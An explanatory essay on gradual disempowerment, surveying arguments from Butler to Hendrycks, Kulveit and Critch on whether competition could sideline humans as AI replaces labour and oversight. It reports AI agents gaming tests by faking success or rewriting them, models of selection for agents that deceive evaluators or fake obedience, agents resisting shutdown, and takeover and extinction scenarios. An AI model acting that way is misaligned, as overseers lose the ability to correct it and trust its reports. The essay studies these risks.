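# Would Technological Systems Come to Eliminate or Marginalise Humans? Selection, Competition and Gradual Disempowerment

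## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace people in them, with no sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the idea its name, and by October 2026 the American broadcaster CBS News had covered it in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The idea reflects a wider worry that competition between firms, states and AI systems favours whichever of them depend least on people. Some writers expect such competition to take away people's influence, and perhaps their livelihoods or lives. Others think the people who build, own and regulate the machines would prevent this.

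Suppose two firms sell accounting software, and both use AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and testing code) to do the programming. At each firm, an engineer reviews every change before customers get it. Then one firm stops these reviews. Its new features now arrive in an hour instead of two days, and some customers switch to it. The other firm's managers think review is prudent and would rather keep it, but they drop it too because they want to keep their customers. People now matter less at both firms, although nobody at either firm wanted that.

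Parts of this story have already happened. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at StrongDM, a security software company, whose rules forbid people to write or review code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team, three engineers at first and later seven, that directed the company's programming agent, Codex, to produce about a million lines of code in five months. People on that team could review changes but did not have to. Lopopolo's reason was that when agents produce changes far faster than people can read them, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Neither team says that pressure from a rival made it work this way, so the competitive half of the story is still only an illustration.

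The question is whether competition could favour systems that need people less, even if no human or machine wants to get rid of people. This could happen only if needing people less gave a system a real advantage and nothing outside the competition, such as a law, an owner or an electorate, cancelled that advantage.

### Incentives without a mind

A system such as a market or a firm has an incentive to do something, in the sense used here, if doing it raises the system's chance of surviving or growing. This doesn't require the system to have wishes. Its incentives depend on its surroundings, and they exist whether or not anyone has noticed them.

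Selection turns facts of this kind into change. It needs variants that differ in some lasting way. The variants must multiply, grow or be imitated, and some must survive and spread more than others because of their differences. Any regular process that meets these conditions exerts a selection pressure, even if it has no purpose.

Some arithmetic shows how little has to happen. Suppose that firms without human review hold 10 per cent of a market and grow by 20 per cent a year, while firms with review hold the rest and grow by 10 per cent. Each year the ratio of unreviewed to reviewed business rises by a factor of 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. After *t* years it stands at

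(10/90) × (1.2/1.1)^*t*

which comes to about one half of the market after 25 years and about nine tenths after 50. In all that time no firm has failed or changed its policy, and the firms with review have grown every single year. The same sum runs the other way if unreviewed code breaks often enough to slow growth. Selection favours whatever pays, and whether it pays to shed people is a question of fact which the arithmetic cannot settle.

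In practice a market would take less than 50 years to change, because managers look ahead. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this would happen. The first firms and politicians to hand decisions to AI do not feel disempowered, because they succeed, and their success persuades competitors to follow. If a board later tries to overrule its AI's advice, the company's share price may fall. Reliance on AI therefore spreads both because those who resist it lose out and because competitors imitate those who adopt it, and imitation is much faster.

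An arms race has fewer competitors and harsher penalties. States try different weapons and chains of command and copy what seems to win, and those that fall behind lose territory or influence. With so few competitors, we can observe little weeding out, and states adapt mostly because they fear it.

Training an AI model also meets the conditions, with ways of behaving as the variants. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The behaviour that spreads may therefore not be what the developers intended. McCarthy's team had the same problem outside training when it judged its agents' code by tests alone. An agent could pass a narrowly written test with code that just reported success, or it could rewrite the test. The team then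 moved many of its checks outside the code that the agents were working on.

Selection can still be resisted. A monopolist can keep habits that would ruin a firm in a crowded market. A rule can also remove the variation on which selection works, but it has to bind every competitor, including those abroad. If all firms must have a person review their code, none can gain by skipping the review.

### Marginalised, or eliminated

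Losing influence is different from dying out, and an argument for one is not automatically an argument for the other. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer but control a shrinking share of what happens. Wages might fall towards nothing as a share of national income while people live comfortably on investments or public payments. Elections might continue while officials rely on AI systems to draft and explain the laws. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever but who are marginal in the surrounding states.

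Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms. The economy might be rich, but machines would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving them unable to afford necessities. Extinction could follow, but only if nobody with the power to set resources aside for people were willing to do so. A reader may well find relative disempowerment likely and absolute disempowerment far-fetched, and several writers in this debate treat the two separately.

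*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes by which AI could destroy or sideline humanity, distinguishes losing influence from losing it permanently. It uses *H* for effective human agency at a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), and *Q* for the prospects of recovery, where a low *Q* means a high estimated probability that the loss is permanent. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of ever restoring it. A country under foreign occupation, for example, may have a low *H* and still regain its independence. *H* does not specify how influence is spread among people, yet "humans" have hardly kept control if a few hundred owners steer everything.

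### How this differs from a takeover by AI

Much of the writing on AI risk describes something more abrupt. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. They think AI systems much more capable than people would very likely pursue goals of their own, and that these would very likely be the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if such systems are built with present methods. On this account, the danger comes from the AI system's own goals.

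Gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems to have such goals. According to 80,000 Hours, it could happen even if developers prevent AI systems from scheming or seeking power, because the systems would be following human directions throughout. Solving the technical problem of making each AI system do what its user asks may therefore not prevent it. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenario has its own assumption, which is that AI keeps improving without interruption.

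Philosophers have not yet settled on terms for these outcomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises Bales's distinction between domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, where they undermine people's ability to get what is worth having; and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Bales wrote about AI takeover, but competition without any hostile machine could also plausibly produce disenfranchisement, which is close to relative disempowerment, and, at the extreme, incapacitation. Domination, however, would seem to require someone or something that rules.

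### Labour and oversight

A system that comes to need people less may be using less human labour or less human oversight. Human labour is the work people do to produce something. Human oversight is people reviewing, approving or being able to stop what an automated system does.

StrongDM is right to have separate rules for human labour and human oversight, because a firm can give up one and keep the other. If agents write all the code and an engineer approves every change, the firm has given up human labour in writing code but kept oversight. This still seems to be the usual arrangement. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey in which 82 per cent of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code. A delivery company keeps human labour but gives up oversight if its software assigns routes, sets pay and dismisses drivers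 without a manager's involvement.

People whose labour is no longer needed lose their wages and the power to strike, while those who no longer oversee a system may keep their salaries but lose the ability to see what it is doing and stop it. Discussing StrongDM's rules, Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) remarks that a team building security infrastructure had come to see human review as an obstacle, where others would call it a safeguard. It argues that existing regulation is not ready for this.

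Oversight also comes in degrees. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a program at the AI company Anthropic that sorts each proposed code change by risk and requires approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to certain parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team says it kept review but moved most of the reading to machines. At OpenAI, Lopopolo's engineers stopped writing code and mostly stopped reading it, but they still chose what to build and judged whether the result was acceptable.

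People can also lose control gradually while keeping their job titles. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the current design of AI agents impedes effective oversight and that long use of AI erodes the skills an overseer needs. If they are right, the number of decisions a person signs off will overstate the number that person controls.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. Lopopolo's handful of engineers is one such team, and it estimates that it built its product in about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. The study warns that such teams could win on efficiency while their output drifts away from what people working alone would have valued.

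### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Osmani, Lunt and Wang report that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes about 90 per cent of the code of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The number of changes entering Anthropic's main body of code rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, far more than its engineers could read line by line. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A leading firm can evidently hold a product back despite fierce competition, but it is harder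 to say for how long.

### Four positions and where they part

The argument from natural selection is that competition eliminates whatever does not help a system to win, and that this will often include care for people. The argument from dependence, which Kulveit and colleagues make, is that institutions serve people largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and will serve them less as that need fades. The argument from rulers' interests is that whoever controls the machines would have less reason to make concessions to everyone else, and that a transition in stages could keep the public from rebelling until rebellion no longer works. The opposing view is that existing institutions will keep people in control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, to elect representatives and to regulate AI.

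The disagreement comes down to five points:

- whether AI systems evolve as wild organisms do, with nobody choosing the survivors, or as livestock do under a breeder;
- whether removing human labour and human oversight actually pays, once errors and liability enter the accounts;
- whether people who no longer earn wages could keep their position through what they own;
- whether states that need their citizens less really do treat them worse;
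- whether people would notice the change and act on it while they still have leverage, meaning something to withhold that others need, such as work, taxes or military service.

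## The argument from natural selection: competition discards what does not help a system win

The argument from natural selection is the oldest and most sweeping of the four positions. On this view, firms, armies and governments have looked after people because doing so helped them win, and they will stop once machines do people's work better for less. The argument's first author expected machines to treat people kindly, but later writers mostly gave up that hope.

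### Butler, Moravec and Bostrom

The English writer Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared. Butler treated machines as a new form of life, one that people were improving far faster than nature improves plants and animals, and he expected it to overtake its makers. But he thought the machines would be kind, because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals" (quoted in Lo and Zhao, 2026, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*). That was true of the machines of 1863, which people built and repaired, but it gives no reason to expect kindness from machines that can build and repair themselves. The comparison with animals is also not very reassuring, since people depend on pigs and chickens and keep most of them in factory farms. Butler himself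 did not want to live on such terms, and he ended by calling for a war to the death in which people would destroy every machine.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, dropped the assumption of dependence. In *Robot* (1999) he compared people with the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, even if the robots had no hostility towards them. But he pointed out that no real market is completely free, and he thought governments could tax the robot industries to support people.

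In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried about what might be lost even if humanity's successors flourished. He imagined minds running on computers and competing for work. Minds that spent time on friendship, play or art would lose ground to minds that only worked. Some might replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules until nothing conscious remained, and the economy would keep growing with nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom presented this as a possibility and proposed preventing it with a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making authority at the top, democratic or otherwise, that is strong enough to keep competition in check.

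### Kaczynski's self-propagating systems

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, thought that no such authority could last. He killed three people with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995 (Moen 2019, *The Unabomber's Ethics*) and later developed his theory in prison.

In *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself*, Kaczynski (2011) defines a self-propagating system as one that tends to promote its own survival and propagation, either by growing or by giving rise to new systems that share some of its traits. Examples include organisms and also groups such as wolf packs, nations, companies, trade unions and political parties, whether or not their members intend it. Kaczynski says that the systems with the traits best suited to surviving and spreading will tend to do so better than others, which he admits is a tautology.

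Kaczynski's general rule is that, in the short term, natural selection favours systems that pursue their own immediate advantage with little or no regard for long-term consequences. In a hypothetical forested region divided among small rival kingdoms, those that clear more forest grow more crops, feed more people and field bigger armies. They conquer the kingdoms that spare their trees for later generations and end up with the whole region, but then deforestation ruins them too. Moen reports a modern case from Kaczynski's later work, in which a group that gives up fossil fuels loses the energy and also leaves more of it to its rivals.

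The story of the kingdoms works only because the neighbours attack before the soil gives out. Kaczynski allows for two outcomes in his other example, which comes from banking. One savings bank invests heavily in a property boom, pays higher interest and draws depositors away from a cautious competitor. A few years later the boom ends and the reckless bank fails. By then it may have driven the cautious bank out of business, or the cautious bank may have merely shrunk, in which case it is the only one left. Kaczynski says he cannot prove his propositions, but believes them because they are intuitively plausible and fit how organisms and organisations behave.

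Kaczynski (2020), in *Anti-Tech Revolution* (first published in 2016), applied the rule to people. He argued that systems take care of people, including the elite, only to the extent that doing so benefits the systems. To keep their place, people would have to offer more value for their cost than any machine, and people are expensive to maintain. Governments and companies already support many people who produce nothing, such as the very old and the severely disabled. Kaczynski argued that they do so because they still need everybody else. The useful majority feels compassion and, more importantly, its members expect to grow old themselves and would bitterly resent a system that threw such people away. Once nobody is useful, systems would no longer have this reason to support those who produce nothing, and selection would favour systems that eliminate people, whether abruptly or in stages.

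For this to happen, machines would only have to make better technical decisions about the survival and growth of the systems they served. They would not have to write music or hold a conversation. Kaczynski also did not think people could save themselves by merging with machines, because competition would strip out the human parts as soon as artificial ones did the job more cheaply. He cited cuts to pensions and benefits in Europe and the United States, and rising American poverty, as signs that systems were already growing callous. This is weak evidence, since ageing populations and the 2008 financial crisis also put pressure on benefits.

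His main forecast, however, was that the technological system would destroy itself. Fast transport and instant communication let a few systems compete across the whole planet, and because each has to seek power in the short term, he thought they would wreck the conditions on which all complex life depends. He thought a single world authority would not prevent this. Without an outside enemy its factions would turn on one another, new rivals would evolve ways of escaping its notice, and a breakdown anywhere would still spread quickly through a tightly linked world. He expected few people or none to survive. The passage about useless people describes what would follow if he were wrong about the collapse, so a reader can accept either forecast without the other.

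### Hendrycks's premises

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) narrowed the argument from systems in general to AI agents. He directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. His premise is that competing AI agents vary and that people copy the successful ones. An army, a bank and a private user will each want a different agent. Developers make new versions by modifying old ones or by reusing their designs and training data, and companies with weak products imitate companies with strong ones. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers, in which Internet Explorer died out and Microsoft built its replacement, Edge, on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

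He then argues that pressure from firms and militaries will push people to hand over control. Supervisors check an agent's work carefully at first, find nothing to correct for months or years, and stop checking to save time. Organisations give their agents broader goals, then bank accounts, then the power to hire and fire, and those that refuse lose to competitors that agree. Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later programs taught themselves and performed better, but people understood them less. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that they would accept an agent that worked against them, because they would then lose some of the performance too.

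The last premise is that selfish variants spread. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and more, so it will tend to do better. Similarly, an agent that its owners can easily switch off is more likely to disappear than one that has worked its way into daily operations. Biologists have explained why animals often help one another, but in lecture slides that share the paper's title, Hendrycks doubts that any of these mechanisms would protect people. Helping in return for help requires a partner with something to offer, and people would have little to offer far more capable agents. Helping relatives requires a common inheritance. Groups that succeed by cooperating might consist entirely of AIs.

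Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that spreads an agent at the expense of others, whatever the intention. He says an agent that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. Such agents will surely spread. But the catastrophic conclusion depends on the spread of agents that deceive their owners or resist being switched off, and it does not follow that these will spread too.

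Hardly anyone would deny that AI agents vary and that developers copy them. The argument also depends on the empirical claim that competition is strong enough to override what people want from their machines, and that it rewards traits that harm people. Hendrycks calls the argument "a question of degree", since the intensity of evolution depends on how much competition and variation there is. He judges that both are probably high but does not measure them. Scientists still disagree about this. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defend a similar warning against the objection that AI systems are domesticated rather than wild. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a reproducible way of telling when an AI system has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

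### How large an advantage, and for how long

Growth rates for firms with and without human review, invented as before for illustration, show how much depends on the degree. Suppose that firms without human review produce 1 per cent of an industry's output and grow by 8 per cent a year, while firms with review produce the other 99 per cent and grow by 5 per cent. The firms without review reach half of all output after *t* years, where

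(1.08/1.05)^*t* = 99

which gives *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.08/1.05), or about 163 years. If they grow by 25 per cent a year instead of 8, they need only about 26 years.

Now suppose that each firm without review also runs a 10 per cent risk every year of losing half its output, perhaps because faulty code that nobody read brings down its service. On average this multiplies output by 0.95 a year. The firms growing at 25 per cent now need about 37 years. The firms growing at 8 per cent never reach that point, because their average growth falls below 3 per cent a year while their competitors grow by 5 per cent. A yearly risk of about 6 per cent is enough to cancel their advantage in growth, while for the faster firms the risk would have to reach 32 per cent.

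These calculations assume that many firms fail independently. If they all rely on the same AI model and fail together, even the fast growers would need 44 years or more on average, because losing half the group at once reduces compound growth more than the same losses spread evenly over the years.

The advantage also has to last. Suppose the firms growing at 25 per cent, now without any risk of failure, lose their lead after ten years because their competitors have found a way to review code without slowing down. Their share of output will then level off at about 5 per cent. If the lead lasts 20 years, it will level off at about 25 per cent. A rule that removed the growth gap, such as a tax on unreviewed work set at the right level, would also stop their share from rising, but it would not reduce it. To bring review back, the rule would have to make reviewing code more profitable than skipping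 review.

The outcome therefore depends on how large the advantage is and how long it lasts. Butler, Kaczynski and Hendrycks give reasons to expect machines to have an advantage, but a tiny or short-lived one would change very little within a human lifetime.

### Cowen's complaint and the models built since

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had offered no formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many. He also could not see how the paper supported a probability of doom above 80 per cent, the figure he attributed to Hendrycks.

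Cowen wanted a model to include two assumptions. The first is that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. The second is that people can use the kind of contract that employers use with workers they cannot always watch, and stop investing in AIs that shirk. Cowen doubted that most people look for ruthlessness in an assistant. Hendrycks had a partial answer, because he pointed out in his paper that people may also adopt a product that merely appears useful. But he had not worked out which effect would be stronger.

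Two models from 2026 go some way towards this. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Harris begins with the Price equation, which Hendrycks also cites to show that Darwinian reasoning applies outside biology. It splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

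change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average change in *z* from parent to offspring

Here *z* is the trait, *f* is the number of offspring and *f̄* is the average of *f*. The covariance measures selection and is negative if individuals with more of the trait leave fewer offspring. The other term, which weights each parent by its number of offspring, covers any change in the trait between parent and offspring, including change by deliberate redesign.

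The two terms can have opposite effects. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all AI agents defer to human reviewers, and that those that do not defer leave 20 per cent more copies. Selection alone would cut the deferring share from 50 to about 45 per cent in one generation. If developers then retrain one in ten of the new non-deferring agents to defer, the share rises to about 51 per cent. In these terms, Hendrycks expects selection to outweigh redesign.

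When programs design their successors, the redesign term can be so large that fitness does not rise at all. For example, each program in a line might design a slightly worse successor, and the line would decline for ever. Harris proves that fitness does converge on the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy of itself. The second condition may not be hard to meet, since developers can store an old model and run it again. Harris also shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's success on top of its real ability, evolution selects for both ability and deception. This bears on Cowen's hope that AIs will evolve to please us. Harris suggests that the danger would be smaller if programs earned computing power through objective tests rather than human judgement.

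The model by Lo and Zhao comes closer to what Cowen asked for, because people in it reward the AIs that help them. Each copy of an AI either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people or spends everything on multiplying. Selection favours AIs that always help if

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*

where *B* is the reward, as a fraction of what a copy normally earns. People give it to a helpful copy with probability *s* and to a self-serving one with probability 1 − *s*. If helping costs 10 per cent and *s* is 0.8, a reward of about 17 per cent is enough. If people can barely tell the two kinds apart, so that *s* is 0.55, the reward has to equal everything that a copy earns. Cowen's optimism is justified in this model as long as people can recognise good behaviour and go on paying for it.

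Selection can favour helpful AIs even without such rewards. Copies of the same model share software and hardware, so they can all fail at once, and people may restore the helpful ones first. With a 2 per cent chance of such a failure in each training cycle and the same 10 per cent cost of helping, selection favours AIs that help at most a fifth of the time. They stop helping altogether once their own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what people provide. People also have to judge helpfulness well, because selection favours no help at all if *s* is below about 0.86.

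Butler's reassurance therefore needs a correction, because dependence on people favours machines that benefit people only if people support those machines over others. Otherwise, an AI that makes people richer or healthier also benefits its rivals, which draw on the same human support without contributing to it. A weaker form of Butler's idea holds in Lo and Zhao's model, where AIs that cannot recover from failures by themselves cannot drive the human population to zero, because a shrinking population leaves them without people to repair them.

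Penalties, which serve some of the same purposes as Cowen's contracts, can fail when inspectors make mistakes. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, inspectors misjudge one AI in ten. Obeying reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, and faking obedience reduces it by 15 per cent. Real obedience wins only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of an AI's offspring. Selfish AIs keep their advantage if the penalty is lighter, while a heavier penalty favours faking, because inspectors sometimes punish honest AIs by mistake but never catch the fakers.

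People can die out in this model when AIs can outgrow them without human help and selection leaves too little helpful behaviour to sustain the human population. However, Lo and Zhao assume that self-serving AI activity reduces human population growth, rather than deriving this from the competition for land, energy or other resources that was central to Moravec's argument.

Selection in the model can also be slow. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after people stop controlling which AIs may multiply. With fifty training cycles per human generation, AIs behaved helpfully at least 87 per cent of the time throughout the first generation, although selection favoured 48 per cent or less. They typically needed between 12 and 45 human generations to approach the favoured level, so helpful behaviour could last for decades after the incentives had turned against it. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds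 as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the chance of shared failures, the accuracy of human judgement and the ability of AIs to recover unaided are hard to estimate.

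## The argument from dependence: institutions serve people because they need them

In Lo and Zhao's model, AIs that need people for repairs cannot drive the human population to zero. Governments also need people as taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need them as workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions treat people well largely because of this need, and will treat them worse as machines take over the work. Their argument requires only that people become less useful than machines, whereas Hendrycks's requires selfish traits to spread among AI agents.

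The paper came out in January 2025, and a version followed in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In that version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warned that the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible".

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large institutions broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
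2. Two things keep them in line. One is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, which comes from the institutions' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If institutions rely less on people, explicit control and implicit alignment will both weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
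5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they fail together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps even to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that their opening claim is only that people get something from present institutions that they could lose, not that those institutions are just.

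The argument depends mainly on the idea that institutions serve people because they rely on them, and on the prediction that explicit control will weaken as this reliance does. The prediction is not obvious, since people keep the vote when they lose their jobs. But a vote changes something only if officials and police act on the result, and a boycott hurts a firm only if it needs the boycotters' money. If machines did the officials' work and bought the firm's products, people could still vote and boycott, but with less effect.

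The claim that failures spread is almost as important, because otherwise a healthy state could repair a failing economy. The claim that AI systems will pursue bad incentives more effectively is not essential to the argument. It mainly gives a reason to expect faster change. The final claim involves a large step from people having no influence to people having no food.

### The economy, culture and the state

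Consumer spending makes up nearly 70 per cent of output in the United States when output is measured by spending, and workers' pay makes up nearly 60 per cent when it is measured by income. Most people live on what they earn, so firms do well by making things that working people want. Someone can buy coffee because an employer finds their work worth paying for, and the purchase pays growers, shippers and cafés to supply more. Once machines do the work more cheaply, the money goes to the machines' owners, and production follows what the owners want.

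This could lead to either relative or absolute disempowerment, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose output grows fivefold, from 100 to 500, and workers have no income except their pay. If pay falls from 60 to 20 per cent of output, workers' total pay still rises from 60 to 100. They can buy more than before, but the share of the economy that their spending directs falls by two-thirds. If pay falls below 12 per cent of output, workers earn less in total than before. At 5 per cent, they earn 25, less than half their original pay, and they may also have to outbid machine industries for land and energy.

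Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons why firms would replace people even if nobody wanted the overall result. Firms that keep slower and more expensive workers lose ground to their competitors. AI also scales better, because a firm can copy a trained system for the price of more computing power but has to train each new employee separately. There is also a governance gap, since employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, while few comparable rules or charges apply to AI systems. Finally, students and employers who expect machines to take over a trade will invest less in human skill, which makes people even less able to compete. Governments could narrow the governance gap by taxing machine work as they tax wages. They cannot make people as easy to copy as software, but they could restrict where firms use AI systems.

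Ideas and customs have so far needed people to believe them and pass them on. This has limited how harmful they could be, because an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have almost none today. The limit is loose, since the Shakers kept going for generations by taking in converts and orphans, but it rules out a lasting culture in which everybody stops growing food. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and increasingly communicate with one another, ideas could spread even if they didn't help keep anybody fed or productive.

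Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique that rejects much of the paper, accepts that this limit has existed and would no longer hold. It replies that people would still be the audience, with a strong instinct to stay alive and, it expects, most of the money, so they would reject ideas that harm them. Kulveit answered in the discussion below the critique that culture largely determines what an audience wants. He gave the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, which influence right-wing debate in America although their owners have almost no money. Another participant doubted that volume would decide the matter. In this view, even if groups favourable to people paid for only 1 per cent of AI-made content, that might be enough to make their content as engaging as the rest, and people could then choose what appealed to them. Kulveit's example shows that people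 can influence others far richer than themselves, but it falls far short of showing that an audience would embrace ideas that ruin it.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. The hardliners' coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. A government with obedient drones would not face that risk, and one funded by taxes from AI companies would have less to fear from a strike. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded by oil or other resources, as the nearest precedent. They also think governments may come to see human decision-making as an inefficiency and a security risk.

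### Why one institution may not rescue another

If wages disappear, the state could tax the owners of the machines and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues do not rule this out, but they point out that the influence institutions have on one another can work for or against human values. Voters can use the state to restrain firms, but firms can use their profits to lobby for looser rules and to pay for content that presents automation as progress. Looser rules then bring in more profit, which firms can spend on further influence. As firms' earnings grow and wages shrink, firms become stronger relative to voters.

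Using one institution to correct another also shifts the burden to the one making the correction. Citizens who live on public payments depend on the state for their food as well as their rights, at a time when the state no longer needs their taxes. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the critique's author asked why people would then rely on the state more than they do today, when everyone's property already depends on it. A defender of the paper replied that people who lose their savings can still live on their wages, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve.

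In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a personal reply to objections, Kulveit (2025) compares many of his conversations to a shell game, in which the pea is always under a different shell. When he raises the loss of wages, people answer that the state will redistribute income. When he asks why the state would, they point to democratic institutions and cultural values, and when he asks what will sustain those, they suggest an economic or political remedy. Kulveit finds each answer reasonable by itself, but he objects that the economy, culture and the state would all be losing their need for people at the same time.

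A small calculation shows why the timing is important. Suppose the economy, culture and the state each serve people at a level of 100, and every year each one moves to the average of all three. If automation cuts the economy to 70 and leaves the other two alone, all three settle at 90, so culture and the state have reversed most of the economy's decline. If automation cuts all three to 70 at once, they stay at 70.

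In the discussion of the critique, a co-author of the paper argued that the economy and culture could easily drag each other down. The critique's author replied that it was unclear why institutions that start out in good condition would not keep one another that way. Both are right about feedback, which strengthens whatever trend is already under way. The downward trend must have another cause, which in this argument is the falling need for people. Mutual reinforcement makes the danger worse if the claim about dependence is true, but it is not evidence for that claim.

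### Earlier versions of the story

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that trial and error works well only for goals that people can easily measure. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. Testing which messages work can help an adviser persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it will not help Bob find out whether he should. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects society to pursue measurable goals at the expense of others. He predicts that companies will increasingly profit by manipulating customers. Investors in these companies will try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that they have succeeded.

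Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". People do get richer for a while, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, and countries that slow down fall behind. He also describes a more violent possibility, in which training produces AI systems that seek influence and behave well only to gain it. Once people can no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation, a war or natural disaster could set off such a failure, and these systems would stop cooperating.

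The claim that AI will follow bad incentives more effectively is close to the slow half of Christiano's account, but the main mechanism is different. In Christiano's account, people lose control because they cannot specify what they want or check whether they are getting it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if they knew exactly what they wanted, because nobody would need anything from them.

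Competition plays a larger part in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch published in 2021. In his story, companies buy software that helps managers and soon replaces most of them. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. The fastest ones, in fields such as construction and utilities, trade mainly with one another and with robotic factories, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. The courts are of little use because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, who are doing well. By the time people agree the companies are dangerous, they depend on these companies for basic needs and cannot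 shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules either relax them or decline in importance. Humans die out in every version. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one person wanders off briefly or someone else takes the lead. He concludes that correcting or shutting down a single company may achieve little and that societies should also reduce the pressure to compete, though he says more work is needed to establish how much pressure is tolerable. The versions illustrate what he means by a robust process, but they cannot show that real competition is robust, because Critch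 chose how each one ends.

The story also has to explain why the owners let it happen, since a fully automated company can still have shareholders, and they need breathable air. Critch's explanation is that the companies' real objectives come from their training, that nobody fully understands them, and that they do not include keeping people alive.

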